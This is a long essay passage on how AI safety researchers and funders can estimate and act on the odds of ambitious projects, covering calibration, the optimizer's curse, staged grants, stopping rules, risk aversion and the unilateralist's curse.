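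Researchers can learn much faster from short milestones. Suppose Maya writes down 30 of them for the year, gives each an 80% chance, and meets 18. That result is 23 times as likely with a true success rate of 60% as with one of 80%. In one year she would have learned that her "80%" usually means something closer to 60%, and she could correct the later stages of her estimate. Milestones from one project can fail for the same reason, such as an illness or broken software, so the real ratio would be somewhat lower than 23.

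The milestones have to cover whether other people use the work as well as whether it gets finished. Someone who becomes very good at predicting when code will be ready may still have no idea whether anyone wants it. Maya could include "by June, someone I have never met will have run the code" and "by September, a laboratory employee will have asked for a change". These would also give her early evidence for deciding whether to stop.

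General calibration training is an easier way to practise, but it is unclear how much it helps people judge their own plans. Trainees usually answer hundreds of factual questions, state their confidence in each answer, and check whether they are right as often as they expected. Muehlhauser reports that without training, people who are 90% confident might be right only 70% of the time. Doug Hubbard, whose company has trained more than 1,000 people, says that 80% of them become perfectly calibrated on trivia within hours. He also claims that the training predicts success at real forecasts, citing at least one controlled trial, but that trial was not randomized and he sells the training.

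Other research found less carry-over. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. None of these tasks involved a project the participants cared about, where wanting it to succeed is another source of error.

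Training probably works best on cases similar to the ones people will face. Royal Dutch Shell gave its geologists files on old drilling sites with the results removed, and had them estimate the chance of finding oil before telling them what had happened. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated about new sites. Maya could practice on the 40 grants in her reference class by reading each original proposal and writing down a probability of success before looking up the outcome.

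## How should a funder read the odds behind an application?

In her application, Maya puts her project's chance of success at "about 8%, and probably between 3% and 15%". The funder has hundreds of other applications, and most of those applicants took less care over their numbers. The funder's own staff can also estimate the odds, and one large funder has checked such estimates against what happened.

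### How accurate a funder's own forecasts are

Staff at Open Philanthropy could attach forecasts to any grant they recommended, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false, and about half of those came true.

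| Stated chance | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| 0–10% (6% on average) | 12% |
| 70–80% | Slightly less than 70% |
| Over 90% | Slightly more than half |

At the other levels, the stated chances were reasonably close to the results. The group above 90% contains only eight forecasts, so "slightly more than half" presumably means five came true. But if each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time. A funder should therefore be wary when its own staff are almost certain.

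The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Calibration error was small, at about 0.004, so the stated chances were typically off by about 6 percentage points. Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto notes that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser guessed that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that resolution takes research.

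These results may overstate the staff's accuracy. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have read an ambiguous outcome generously. Staff also chose what to forecast, which may explain why forecasts for distant dates were as accurate as those for near ones. Many overdue forecasts hadn't been scored because their grants weren't yet up for renewal, so the scored ones weren't a random sample. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a newer count under either of its names.

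Nearly all of Prieto's examples are milestones, such as hiring analysts, winning promises from companies, or doing work that a trusted expert would call very good, and none is about the risk of catastrophe. The resolution figure also doesn't measure how well staff can tell good projects from bad ones. A forecaster who knows that most groups manage to hire someone and few manage to change a law can get some resolution without knowing anything about the group.

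### Why applicants' odds run high

People who overrate their chances are more likely to attempt an ambitious solo project, just as they are more likely to start a business. A funder who trusts applicants' own estimates makes this bias worse, because applicants who claim better odds are then more likely to get the money.

Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of success, but one applicant writes 10% and the other writes 30%. A funder who takes both numbers at face value will pick the second, and next year's applicants will learn to write 30%. They risk little, because few funders follow up on grants and hardly any check the stated odds against the results.

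Discounting every applicant's odds to correct for exaggeration puts honest applicants at a disadvantage and gives applicants a further reason to exaggerate. If most applicants double their odds, a funder can halve everyone's and be right on average, but an honest applicant who writes 8% will then be treated as if the chance were 4%.

A funder does better to ask for odds it can soon check. An applicant could give the probability of reaching each of ten milestones in the first six months, knowing that the funder will score these forecasts before considering a second grant. This helps little with a first application, but it gives anyone who hopes to apply again a reason to be honest. Some applicants might choose easy milestones, so the funder should set a few of them.

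A well-written proposal is weaker evidence than it used to be, since an AI model can write one in minutes. Coefficient Giving warns in the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its call for founders that it automatically filters out submissions its systems identify as AI-generated. The filter saves reading time, but a founder with a good project and poor English might well use AI to write the proposal. Facts a funder can confirm with a phone call, such as who already uses the applicant's software, are harder to fake and more informative than the prose.

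### Correcting for the optimizer's curse

Even if every applicant were honest and every reviewer unbiased, the chosen projects would still tend to disappoint because of the optimizer's curse. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes the example that James Smith and Robert Winkler used when they introduced the term in 2006. In it, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

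Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures that were wrong because of a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is to move every estimate towards the average of its group:

corrected estimate = group average + *k* × (raw estimate − group average)

*k* = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

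The true variance measures how much the projects really differ, and the error variance measures how far off the estimates are. *k* would be 1 if reviewers made no errors, which would leave the estimates unchanged, and 0 if the projects were all equally good, which would give every project the group average.

Take a fund that has 650 applications and can support 40, roughly the position of ACX Grants in 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average application has a 30% chance of success, that true chances vary around this with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then

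*k* = 5² / (5² + 10²) = 25/125 = 0.2.

A reviewers' rating of 60% should be corrected to 30 + 0.2 × 30, or 36%. If the true chances and the errors both follow a bell curve, the 40 highest-rated projects will have an average rating of about 52% but an average true chance of about 34%, so the fund will expect 21 successes and get 14. It would have had 12 if it had chosen 40 applications at random, and 16 if it had known each project's true chance exactly.

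The correction doesn't change which 40 projects the fund picks in this example, because it moves every estimate by the same proportion and keeps their order. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choices need not be bad, but a naive estimate of what they will achieve is too high. The fund should still make the correction, because it may decide that projects with a 34% chance of success aren't worth funding, or that it should save the money for next year.

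The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Denrell and Liu (2012), cited by a commenter on *The optimizer’s curse and wrong-way reductions*, found that the top performers may not be the best when an extreme result is a sign of unreliability. Three applications to the same fund show how.

| Application | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of errors | *k* | Corrected estimate |
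|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extends a tool that people already use | 45% | 5 points | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Typical research proposal | 60% | 10 points | 0.2 | 36% |
| New idea with few comparable cases | 70% | 15 points | 0.1 | 34% |

The correction reverses the order, but it relies on the assumption that new ideas differ from one another no more than the other projects do. If the true chances of new ideas had a standard deviation of 15 points, *k* would be 0.5 and the new idea would have a corrected estimate of 50%, still the highest of the three. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to reject an unusual project. The funder has to ask whether the uncertainty is large compared with the real differences among such projects.

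No funder can observe the true variance directly, and critics doubt that anyone can estimate it well enough for the formula to be useful. One rough method is to have two people rate the same applications separately. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals *k*. But their errors will be correlated, since both read the same pitch and may share the same fashionable opinions, so this method overestimates *k*. A better method is to compare ratings with later results. Under the same assumptions, *k* is the share of the variation in results that the ratings explain. A funder with no records could start with a *k* of 0.2, which is within the range MATS found when it compared applications with mentors' later ratings.

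### Good risks or poor choices?

A funder can be right to make grants even if, after correcting its estimates, it expects most of them to fail. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of the two people who approved Open Philanthropy's grants, called this approach hits-based giving. He was open to projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the successes would be large enough to make up for the failures. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

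Karnofsky pointed to some spectacular successes in philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that led to the Green Revolution in farming, which some credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that he might be seeing only the philanthropists who succeeded, but thought there had been too few of that prominence for this to explain all the successes.

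He also argued that a funder looking for such successes can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement. An idea with both will usually have other funders already.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford argued that hits-based giving without good selection becomes "random giving", and that the average project in a promising field may do less good than a proven charity. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, to anyone who would compare large foundations' successes with their total spending. A volunteer took it on, but Wildeford gave up in 2017 because most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist rarely went back further than 2000.

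The comparison with venture capital also leaves out harm. *High risk, high reward philanthropy* includes the argument that a gold prospector can't find a negative amount of gold. A 90% failure rate is harder to accept if some of the failures do damage than if they all achieve nothing.

A low success rate can reflect either wise risks or poor choices, and a few years of results will rarely show which. Suppose each of a skilled funder's grants has a 1% chance of an enormous success, and each of a careless funder's has a 0.2% chance. After 40 grants, the skilled funder has a 67% chance of having had no enormous success, and the careless funder has a 92% chance. The careless funder is therefore only 1.4 times as likely to have had none.

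Karnofsky suggested some signs that separate a hits-based approach from arrogance: a good funder admits uncertainty, works hard to understand the arguments against an idea, and doesn't deceive or coerce people. These signs are worth looking for, but a funder can show all of them and still be bad at choosing projects.

A funder can learn more from smaller results than from enormous successes because there are more of them. It could rank its grants before paying them and check two years later whether other people use the work from its favourites more often than the work from projects it nearly rejected. If they do, the funder has some skill at choosing, even if none of the projects has changed the world yet. If the favourites do no better, it might as well draw lots among the plausible applications and save the reviewers' time. The funder should also record in advance which grants are long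 shots, so that it can't later describe any failure as a brave bet.

This test can't show whether the funder is right about which kinds of work reduce the risk of catastrophe, because every project it funds could find users and still address the wrong problem.

### Should applicants put a number on their impact?

Some funders, including one that turned Coordinal down, ask applicants to estimate how much their project will reduce the risk of catastrophe.

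Funders who ask for odds have to compare very different projects, and a phrase like "could be very important" fits nearly all of them. In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that the organization may leave a group short of money even when more would do some good, because the extra spending would fall below its bar for return on investment. To apply a bar like that, a funder needs at least a rough estimate of impact. Writing the estimate down also lets other people find weak assumptions in it.

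Critics call the numbers arbitrary, and a simple calculation supports this criticism. To estimate how much a new method will reduce the risk, an applicant might multiply four guesses: the chance that laboratories adopt it, the share of dangerous systems it would cover, how much safer it would make them, and how dangerous they would otherwise be. If each guess is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of nine.

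The optimizer's curse then becomes severe. These errors multiply, so the correction has to use logarithms. If projects' true effects typically differ from the average by a factor of three, *k* is again 0.2, and a funder should credit an applicant who claims 100 times the average impact with 100^0.2, or about 2.5 times the average. If they typically differ by a factor of nine, *k* is 0.5 and the corrected figure is ten times the average. A funder should therefore ignore small differences between such estimates but still give some weight to very large ones.

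Karnofsky conceded that it's often impossible to put a figure on expected value. He proposed approximating it by asking what a project would achieve if it met all its long-term goals, and how much harm it could do if it were misguided. This avoids false precision, but it favours applicants with grand goals unless the funder also asks how likely they are to reach them.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking applicants to estimate things they are poorly placed to judge. An applicant may know better than anyone whether the work will be finished and who is waiting to use it. But applicants have no special knowledge of how dangerous future AI systems will be, and they have a stake in the answer. It makes more sense for applicants to estimate the first two levels of success and for the funder to estimate the last two, using the same assumptions for every application. The funder can then compare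 two methods for the same problem without settling how dangerous AI is, because that assumption affects both equally. But if the funder's assumptions are wrong, they will distort every grant it makes, which is a good reason for a field to have more than one large funder.

### Does the field undervalue founders?

In 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations. By his figures, fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. He thought that more founders would create places for the applicants, and that funders had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. Kidd acknowledged that, as a founder himself, he had an interest in the question.

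One reader replied that the most prominent founders to come out of AI safety started companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the systems that others worry about. Another reader, who had helped with recruiting workshops for MIRI, said their most obvious effect on a participant was that someone uninterested in AI safety decided to work on it, then a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. This reader still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. Kidd thought few start-ups could do serious damage, apart from a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group.

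Others doubted that inexperienced people should found anything, because a founder has no mentor to defer to and gets little feedback. One commenter struggled to think of a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced founder. That observation is useful evidence for a funder, but it comes from memory and omits experienced founders who failed.

The disagreement depends partly on how well funders can choose. Kidd responded to the fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality by saying that funders and training programmes could enforce high standards later. But if their ratings explain only a fifth of the variation in results, they will accept many weak projects and reject many good ones. Encouraging more founders would then bring in some excellent organizations and many poor ones, which is acceptable if the poor ones do no harm and close quickly.

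The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has since mostly agreed with Kidd. In addition to the open call, its Project Tailwind includes talent scouts and a bounty for referring a founder it then funds. But it advises applicants to talk first to people already working on the problem, since some would achieve more by starting a team at an existing organization.

Coefficient Giving also increasingly decides which organizations should exist and then recruits people to run them. Founders recruited this way are less likely to have been selected for overconfidence. But the funder is one of the planners and will tend to share their optimism, so someone who had no part in the idea should estimate its odds.

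That takes staff time, which is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicts that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving will direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick approval helps applicants whose work will soon be out of date, but it leaves less time to find flaws in a plan.

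Rejection is also a weak sign of poor odds because reviewers are scarce. When Scott Alexander asked a grantmaker why several well-known safety groups still lacked money if funders had so much, the grantmaker said that some were waiting in a queue and others wanted a wider mix of donors. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that he turned some down because he couldn't examine them closely enough.

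### Paying in stages

A funder who can't judge a project from its application can pay for the first part and see what happens. Coefficient Giving offers founders three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed |

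Funding a project in stages gives the funder better evidence than any proposal could, and lets it stop before spending much. It is hard to choose what to look for at each stage when there are no sales. At least one condition for the next grant should involve people outside the project, because a finished prototype isn't enough.

Checking takes effort too. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $100,000 for a video game that would explain a problem in AI safety, and almost two years later a critic could find no sign of the game. One of the fund's managers believed that the developer had put in the promised hours, but said that the fund would now probably tie payments for a similar grant to concrete results. Agreeing on those results with an applicant could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application, which may not be worthwhile for a $20,000 grant.

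Coordinal's founder had a more serious complaint, that small grants can keep a project going without letting it succeed. A grant that is too small also makes it hard for the funder to tell whether the project could have succeeded with more support. Suppose that of 100 projects, 10 would succeed with proper support, and the funder continues only those that get outside users in the first year.

| First grant | Of the 10 good projects, how many continue | Of the other 90, how many continue | Chance of success for a project that continues |
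|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Too small | 3 | 9 | 25% |

With the smaller grants, the funder loses seven of the ten good projects instead of two, and will probably record those seven as bad ideas. It may still believe the system is working, because the projects that continue look almost as promising as before.

The first grant therefore has to pay for the test that the second grant depends on. For Maya, that means salary, computing and enough time for outside groups to try her method, with a margin for delay. If the fund can afford only half of that, it should find another donor to share the cost or ask her to test something smaller. Coefficient Giving lets founders apply for more money as soon as their work is going well, in some cases after three months, which makes a gap between grants less likely.

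However, its grants start at $200,000, more than four times the Long-Term Future Fund's average. Someone who needs $60,000 to find out whether an idea works has to look elsewhere, and their only option may be a smaller fund with even less time to read the application.

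## When is a long shot worth taking?

To decide whether to spend 2027 on the project, Maya needs more than her 8% estimate. She needs to know how much good a success would do, and what she would do with the year otherwise.

### The break-even probability

Suppose Maya's best alternative is a job on a laboratory's safety team, and count the good she would do there in a year as 1 unit. Suppose also that her project would do 100 units of good if it succeeded and none if it failed. Its expected value is then 100 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of success, so the project beats the job if *p* is above 1%. That 1% is the project's break-even probability, the chance of success at which it is worth as much as the best alternative.

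Failure is rarely worth exactly nothing, so the general formula is

break-even probability = (*A* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*),

where *A* is the value of the alternative, *S* the value of success and *F* the value of failure. With *A* at 1 and *S* at 100, the value of failure makes a large difference.

| Result of failure | Value of failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| New skills and a useful negative result | 0.5 | 0.5% |
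| Nothing | 0 | 1% |
| A year lost to recovering from burnout | −1 | 2% |
| Damage to other people's work | −10 | 10% |

Misjudging the odds changes the decision to start only if the estimate and the true odds fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If that point is 1%, someone who overestimates a 5% chance as 20% is still right to start. But someone who overestimates a 0.5% chance as 5% gives up a job worth 1 unit for a project with an expected value of 0.5 units.

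Underrating the odds is the worse mistake. A researcher who takes a 5% chance for a 0.5% one chooses a job worth 1 unit over a project worth 5, and loses 4. As long as failure does no harm, wrongly starting a project loses at most the 1 unit from the job, but the loss from wrongly passing one up has no such limit. This is a good argument for leaning towards harmless long shots when the odds are unclear.

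A researcher who estimates a project's chance of success at 20% when it is really 5% may pick it over another with a 10% chance, spend savings on it, or keep going for too long. A funder comparing hundreds of applications needs better estimates than a researcher deciding whether to pursue one project.

Maya's payoff is harder to estimate than her odds. Her 8% is the chance that two outside groups use the method, but most of the value would come from what that use led to. Suppose it would be worth 5 units if it led to nothing more and 200 if it led a laboratory to change its practice, which she thinks would happen one time in five. The average payoff is then 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 5, or 44 units, and the break-even probability is 1/44, or 2.3%. Her whole range of 3% to 15% is above that, so refining the odds wouldn't change her decision. She would do better to check the 200. If the true figure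 is 20, the average payoff is 8 and the break-even probability is 12.5%, which is higher than her 8%, so she should take the job.

A funder can agree with Maya about everything and still turn her down. If its money would do 4 units of good elsewhere, and funding Maya also means losing the 1 unit from her job, her project has to produce 5 units on average. The funder's break-even probability is then 5/44, or 11%.

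### The option to stop

Most researchers can stop a project partway, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose a two-year project gives up 2 units of value, including what the researcher would have achieved elsewhere, and has a 2% chance of producing 60 units. On average it loses 0.8 units, since 0.02 × 60 − 2 = −0.8.

Now suppose the first six months, which cost 0.5 units, end with a test. Of the projects that would succeed, 90% pass, and so do 20% of those that would fail. The researcher stops if the project doesn't pass. Out of 1,000 such projects:

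| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Pass and continue | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Stop after six months | 2 | 784 | 786 |

The 18 successes are worth 1,080 units. The first six months take 500 units of work across all the projects, and the remaining eighteen months take 321 for the 214 that continue. That leaves a net gain of 259 units, or about 0.26 per project. The test loses two successes, worth 120 units, but saves 1,179 units of work on projects that stop. It also lowers the break-even probability from 3.3% to 1.5%.

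The gain depends on how early and how accurate the test is, and on whether the researcher obeys it.

| Version of the project | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No test | −0.80 |
| Test after six months | 0.26 |
| The same test after two months | 0.52 |
| The same test after a year | −0.13 |
| Test after six months, but half of bad projects pass | −0.18 |
| Test after six months, but the researcher ignores a quarter of failed tests | About 0 |

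Coordinal's founder regretted getting the company's best evidence six to ten months too late. In this example, a six-month delay is enough to turn a worthwhile project into a losing one.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a similar example from business. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. An experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10% and make it worth $890 on average after costs. The experiment is therefore worth running if it costs less than $89.

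Kerr and his co-authors argue that venture capital firms work this way, running many small tests and putting more money into the few companies that pass. Investors need the tests because their first impressions are unreliable. At one successful firm, the partners' scores when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The firm had already turned down the companies it liked least, so the scores may have been more useful for rejecting companies than for ranking the ones it chose.

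Investors who rely on tests also favour ideas that are cheap to test. Kerr and colleagues report that venture capitalists largely stopped funding renewable energy production after learning that a company had to build a large plant before anyone knew whether its technology would be profitable. Safety funders could similarly neglect policy work, because a campaign can be going well and still have no results to show after a year. Some projects without an early test will still be worth starting, but they need better odds or a larger benefit to make up for it.

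The option to stop also makes leaving a job look less risky. Earlier studies found that founders earned less than similar employees and took more risk. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that these estimates are biased because they leave out the value of being able to try an idea and drop it. According to the newspaper Dawn, Manso used a survey that followed young Americans for about three decades. People who had tried self-employment earned more on average over their lifetimes, with only slightly more variation, and they typically stayed self-employed for about two years. The data don't separate shopkeepers from people trying to build large companies.

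*Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* likewise finds that people often move between self-employment and paid work, which is consistent with their trying self-employment to learn what they could earn from it. But most studies find that former founders who return to paid work at first earn less than colleagues who never left. A researcher should find out how willing their old employer would be to take them back before treating a year of independent work as a low-risk experiment.

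### Do people stop when they should?

Many people carry on after clear bad news. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* is a study of independent inventors who had received highly informative advice to give up. Of these inventors, 29% still spent more money on their invention and 51% still spent more time on it. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. If researchers ignored 29% of failed tests, the gain of 0.26 in the example would become a small loss.

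Founders may respond better to bad news. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2021) studied competitions for new ventures, some of which privately told the losers how they had ranked. Learning of a low rank raised the share of founders who abandoned their ventures by 13%, so if 40 out of 100 would have quit anyway, about 45 did. Howell considers these founders quite responsive, and a low rank is a weaker reason to quit than an expert's advice to stop.

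Training seems to help founders decide when to drop or change a project. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomized trials in Italy and Britain with 759 firms, most of them very young. About half were taught to work like scientists, by writing down a theory of why their idea should succeed, drawing predictions from it and testing them. During the trials, which lasted up to 16 months, 34% of all the firms dropped their projects. Training raised the chance that a firm did so by 9.8 percentage points, and trained founders stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also more likely to make exactly one major change of plan and less likely to make more than two.

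More quitting helps only if people quit the right projects. The trained firms earned about €7,000 more on average, which suggests they quit the right ones. But many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few firms could have produced much of the difference. The trials were also too short to show whether any abandoned idea would have succeeded later.

People may put off other big changes too. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), people deciding such things as whether to quit a job tossed a coin. Those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss favored carrying on. This supports leaving a failing project sooner, but also leaving a safe job to start a project. The result applies best to people who are already undecided, since few others would let a coin toss influence them.

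A researcher can make stopping easier by writing down a stopping rule before starting. Maya had planned a milestone that a stranger would run her code by June. She could commit to stopping if she misses it, and ask the colleague who decides her borderline cases to hold her to that.

### Who bears the risk?

A project with a good expected value can still be a bad bet for the person who has to live with the result. Venture-backed founders are the clearest example. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) used about 20 years of records and found that founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash when their companies went public or were sold. Almost three-quarters received nothing, while a few received more than a billion dollars. All the founders had worked for less than a normal salary until then.

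Hall and Woodward then asked how much this gamble would be worth to a cautious founder, compared with a safe salaried job. They assumed the founder had a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2. The coefficient measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. At 2, the founder would refuse any coin toss that halved their wealth if they lost, however much they stood to win, and would value the gamble at only slightly more than nothing.

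Successful founders don't seem to love risk for its own sake. In *Missing the boat or sinking the boat*, Mullins and Forlani (2005) asked founders who led some of America's fastest-growing firms to choose among four imaginary ventures. Most preferred the risk of missing a good opportunity to the risk of starting a venture that fails, and 83% picked one of the two ventures with the lowest chance of a loss. Their choices also depended on whether the money at stake was their own or investors'.

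Each extra million is worth much less than the last to someone who spends it on themselves, because the first buys a house and the tenth changes little. The value falls much more slowly for someone who gives the money away. Carl Shulman, who had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's chances, made this case in *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. His example is Sam, a software engineer at Google who is tempted to start a company. If he plans to donate the proceeds to a large problem, the tenth million can do nearly as much good as the first, so he should give more weight to the average payout than to the chance of getting nothing.

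Risk neutrality means valuing a gamble at its average payoff. The argument for it is stronger when the payoff is good in itself, as saving lives is. Saving a second person matters as much as saving the first, so a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth about as much as saving ten for certain.

Even an altruist's returns can diminish, for example if a small field already has more money or more tools of one kind than it can use. Reducing Suffering's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, which builds on Shulman's post, notes that founding a company looks better for people who donate to mainstream causes that can absorb a lot of money. It also predicts that users' results will differ mostly because of how much risk they can tolerate.

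A funder can be closer to risk-neutral than a researcher because it makes many bets. A fund that supports 100 independent projects with a 5% chance each is 99% likely to see at least one succeed. A researcher who attempts ten such projects in a career has a 60% chance of never succeeding. It therefore makes sense for the funder to carry the financial risk by paying the researcher a normal salary from the first day. Start-up founders usually have to wait for a normal salary. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) found that founders' cash pay rises substantially once the company has developed its product.

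A salary doesn't remove all the risk. Rent, health and a career matter to the researcher whatever happens to the project, and affect how much good the researcher can do later. The founders of Arbital and Coordinal both burned out. If recovering from a failed project would take a researcher another year, the break-even probability in the first table doubles from 1% to 2%, even for someone who cares only about helping others. A researcher with no savings and a family to support can reasonably turn down a project that would be right for a colleague with the same odds and more money.

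### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Risk neutrality leads to strange conclusions when the chances are tiny. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one in a billion chance of saving a thousand trillion people who might live in the future. The second saves a million lives on average, so a risk-neutral altruist should choose it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. It holds that a large enough payoff makes a gamble better than any certain good, however small the chance of success.

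Fanaticism is hard to accept because anyone can claim a vast payoff and nobody can check a probability of one in a billion, but it is also hard to reject. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving a million. If they keep accepting a chance 1% smaller each time for a payoff a thousand times larger, about 2,060 steps take them from certainty to a chance of one in a billion. To avoid this, they have to refuse one of the trades and say that a slightly smaller chance of a far larger benefit is worse.

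Someone could refuse a long shot by ignoring all chances below a threshold, such as one in a million. But if ten million people each ignore a one-in-two-million risk that their carelessness will kill a stranger, about five strangers will die. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to resolve this problem.

Most ambitious solo projects can be judged without settling whether to act on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A 1% chance of success is small but ordinary, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller chances. The question matters when an applicant concedes that the project will almost certainly change nothing but defends it by the number of future people at stake. A funder can reasonably give that argument little weight, because no evidence could correct its estimate of either the probability or the payoff.

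For ordinary long shots, the more practical problem is that the size of the payoff is uncertain. If a researcher thinks success is equally likely to be worth 10, 100 or 1,000 units, the average is 370 and the break-even probability is 0.27%. Leaving out the 1,000 lowers the average to 55 and raises the break-even probability to 1.8%. The decision therefore depends mainly on the largest figure, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

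Claims of large payoffs are also subject to the optimizer's curse. If estimates of the payoff were as unreliable as the estimates of impact discussed earlier, a funder would correct a claimed payoff of 100 times the average to between 2.5 and ten times. If the average payoff is as valuable as the alternative, that correction raises the break-even probability from 1% to between 10% and 40%. When payoffs are skewed, as in venture capital, a funder can expect some successes to be enormous, but needs other evidence to believe that a particular applicant's success would be one of them.

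### When a project can do harm

A chance of serious harm can offset the benefit of a higher chance of success. If a project has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 40 units of harm, its expected value is 5 − 4, or 1 unit. The project is worth no more than the job, even though its chance of success is five times the original break-even probability.

People who start harmful projects usually think they are helping, and some start because they underestimate the harm. Suppose five researchers independently discover the same way to bypass the safeguards on AI models. Publishing it would help developers fix the weakness but help criminals more, for a net harm of 1 unit. Each researcher's estimate of the net effect is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each will publish if their own estimate is above zero.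 Each has only a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, but the harm is done if any one of them publishes.

| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does | Chance that a majority favours publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if everyone wants only the common good. Armstrong's reply, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), begins with the similar winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

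As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what the others would decide. In the example, a majority vote among the five researchers would lower the chance of publication from 58% to 3%. If publishing brought 1 unit of benefit instead of harm, a majority would still favour it 97% of the time.

Real groups don't always judge so well. If the five researchers got their opinions from the same few people, they would make similar errors, and a vote would correct fewer of them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors who ignored their contemporaries produced much of what people now regard as progress. But most past mistakes were local and reversible,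 so history may be a poor guide to technologies that could cause a global catastrophe.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to find out why nobody else has tried an idea. It may be an overlooked opportunity, or several people may have considered it and held back because they saw a danger. A researcher can find out by asking people who might have considered it. If nobody had thought of the idea, the fact that it is untried is no evidence of harm. If three careful groups considered and rejected it, the researcher should have a good answer to their reasons before going ahead.

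Legislation is partly protected from the curse because a bill needs a majority and usually a signature, whereas a grant can need only one funder. If four funders decline a project because they fear it would do harm, the fifth can still pay for it, and is more likely than the others to have misjudged it. Funders can reduce the danger by sharing their concerns about harm, though sharing every doubt could let one funder's mistake stop a good project from being funded anywhere.

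People disagree most about harm when the project is a safety start-up. In the forum discussion *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, one of Coordinal's founders described the conflicting advice they had received. Critics said that a company testing models was doing the labs' work for them and making the labs look safer than they were, and that automating safety research would also speed up the development of more capable AI. Some people changed their minds within a month.

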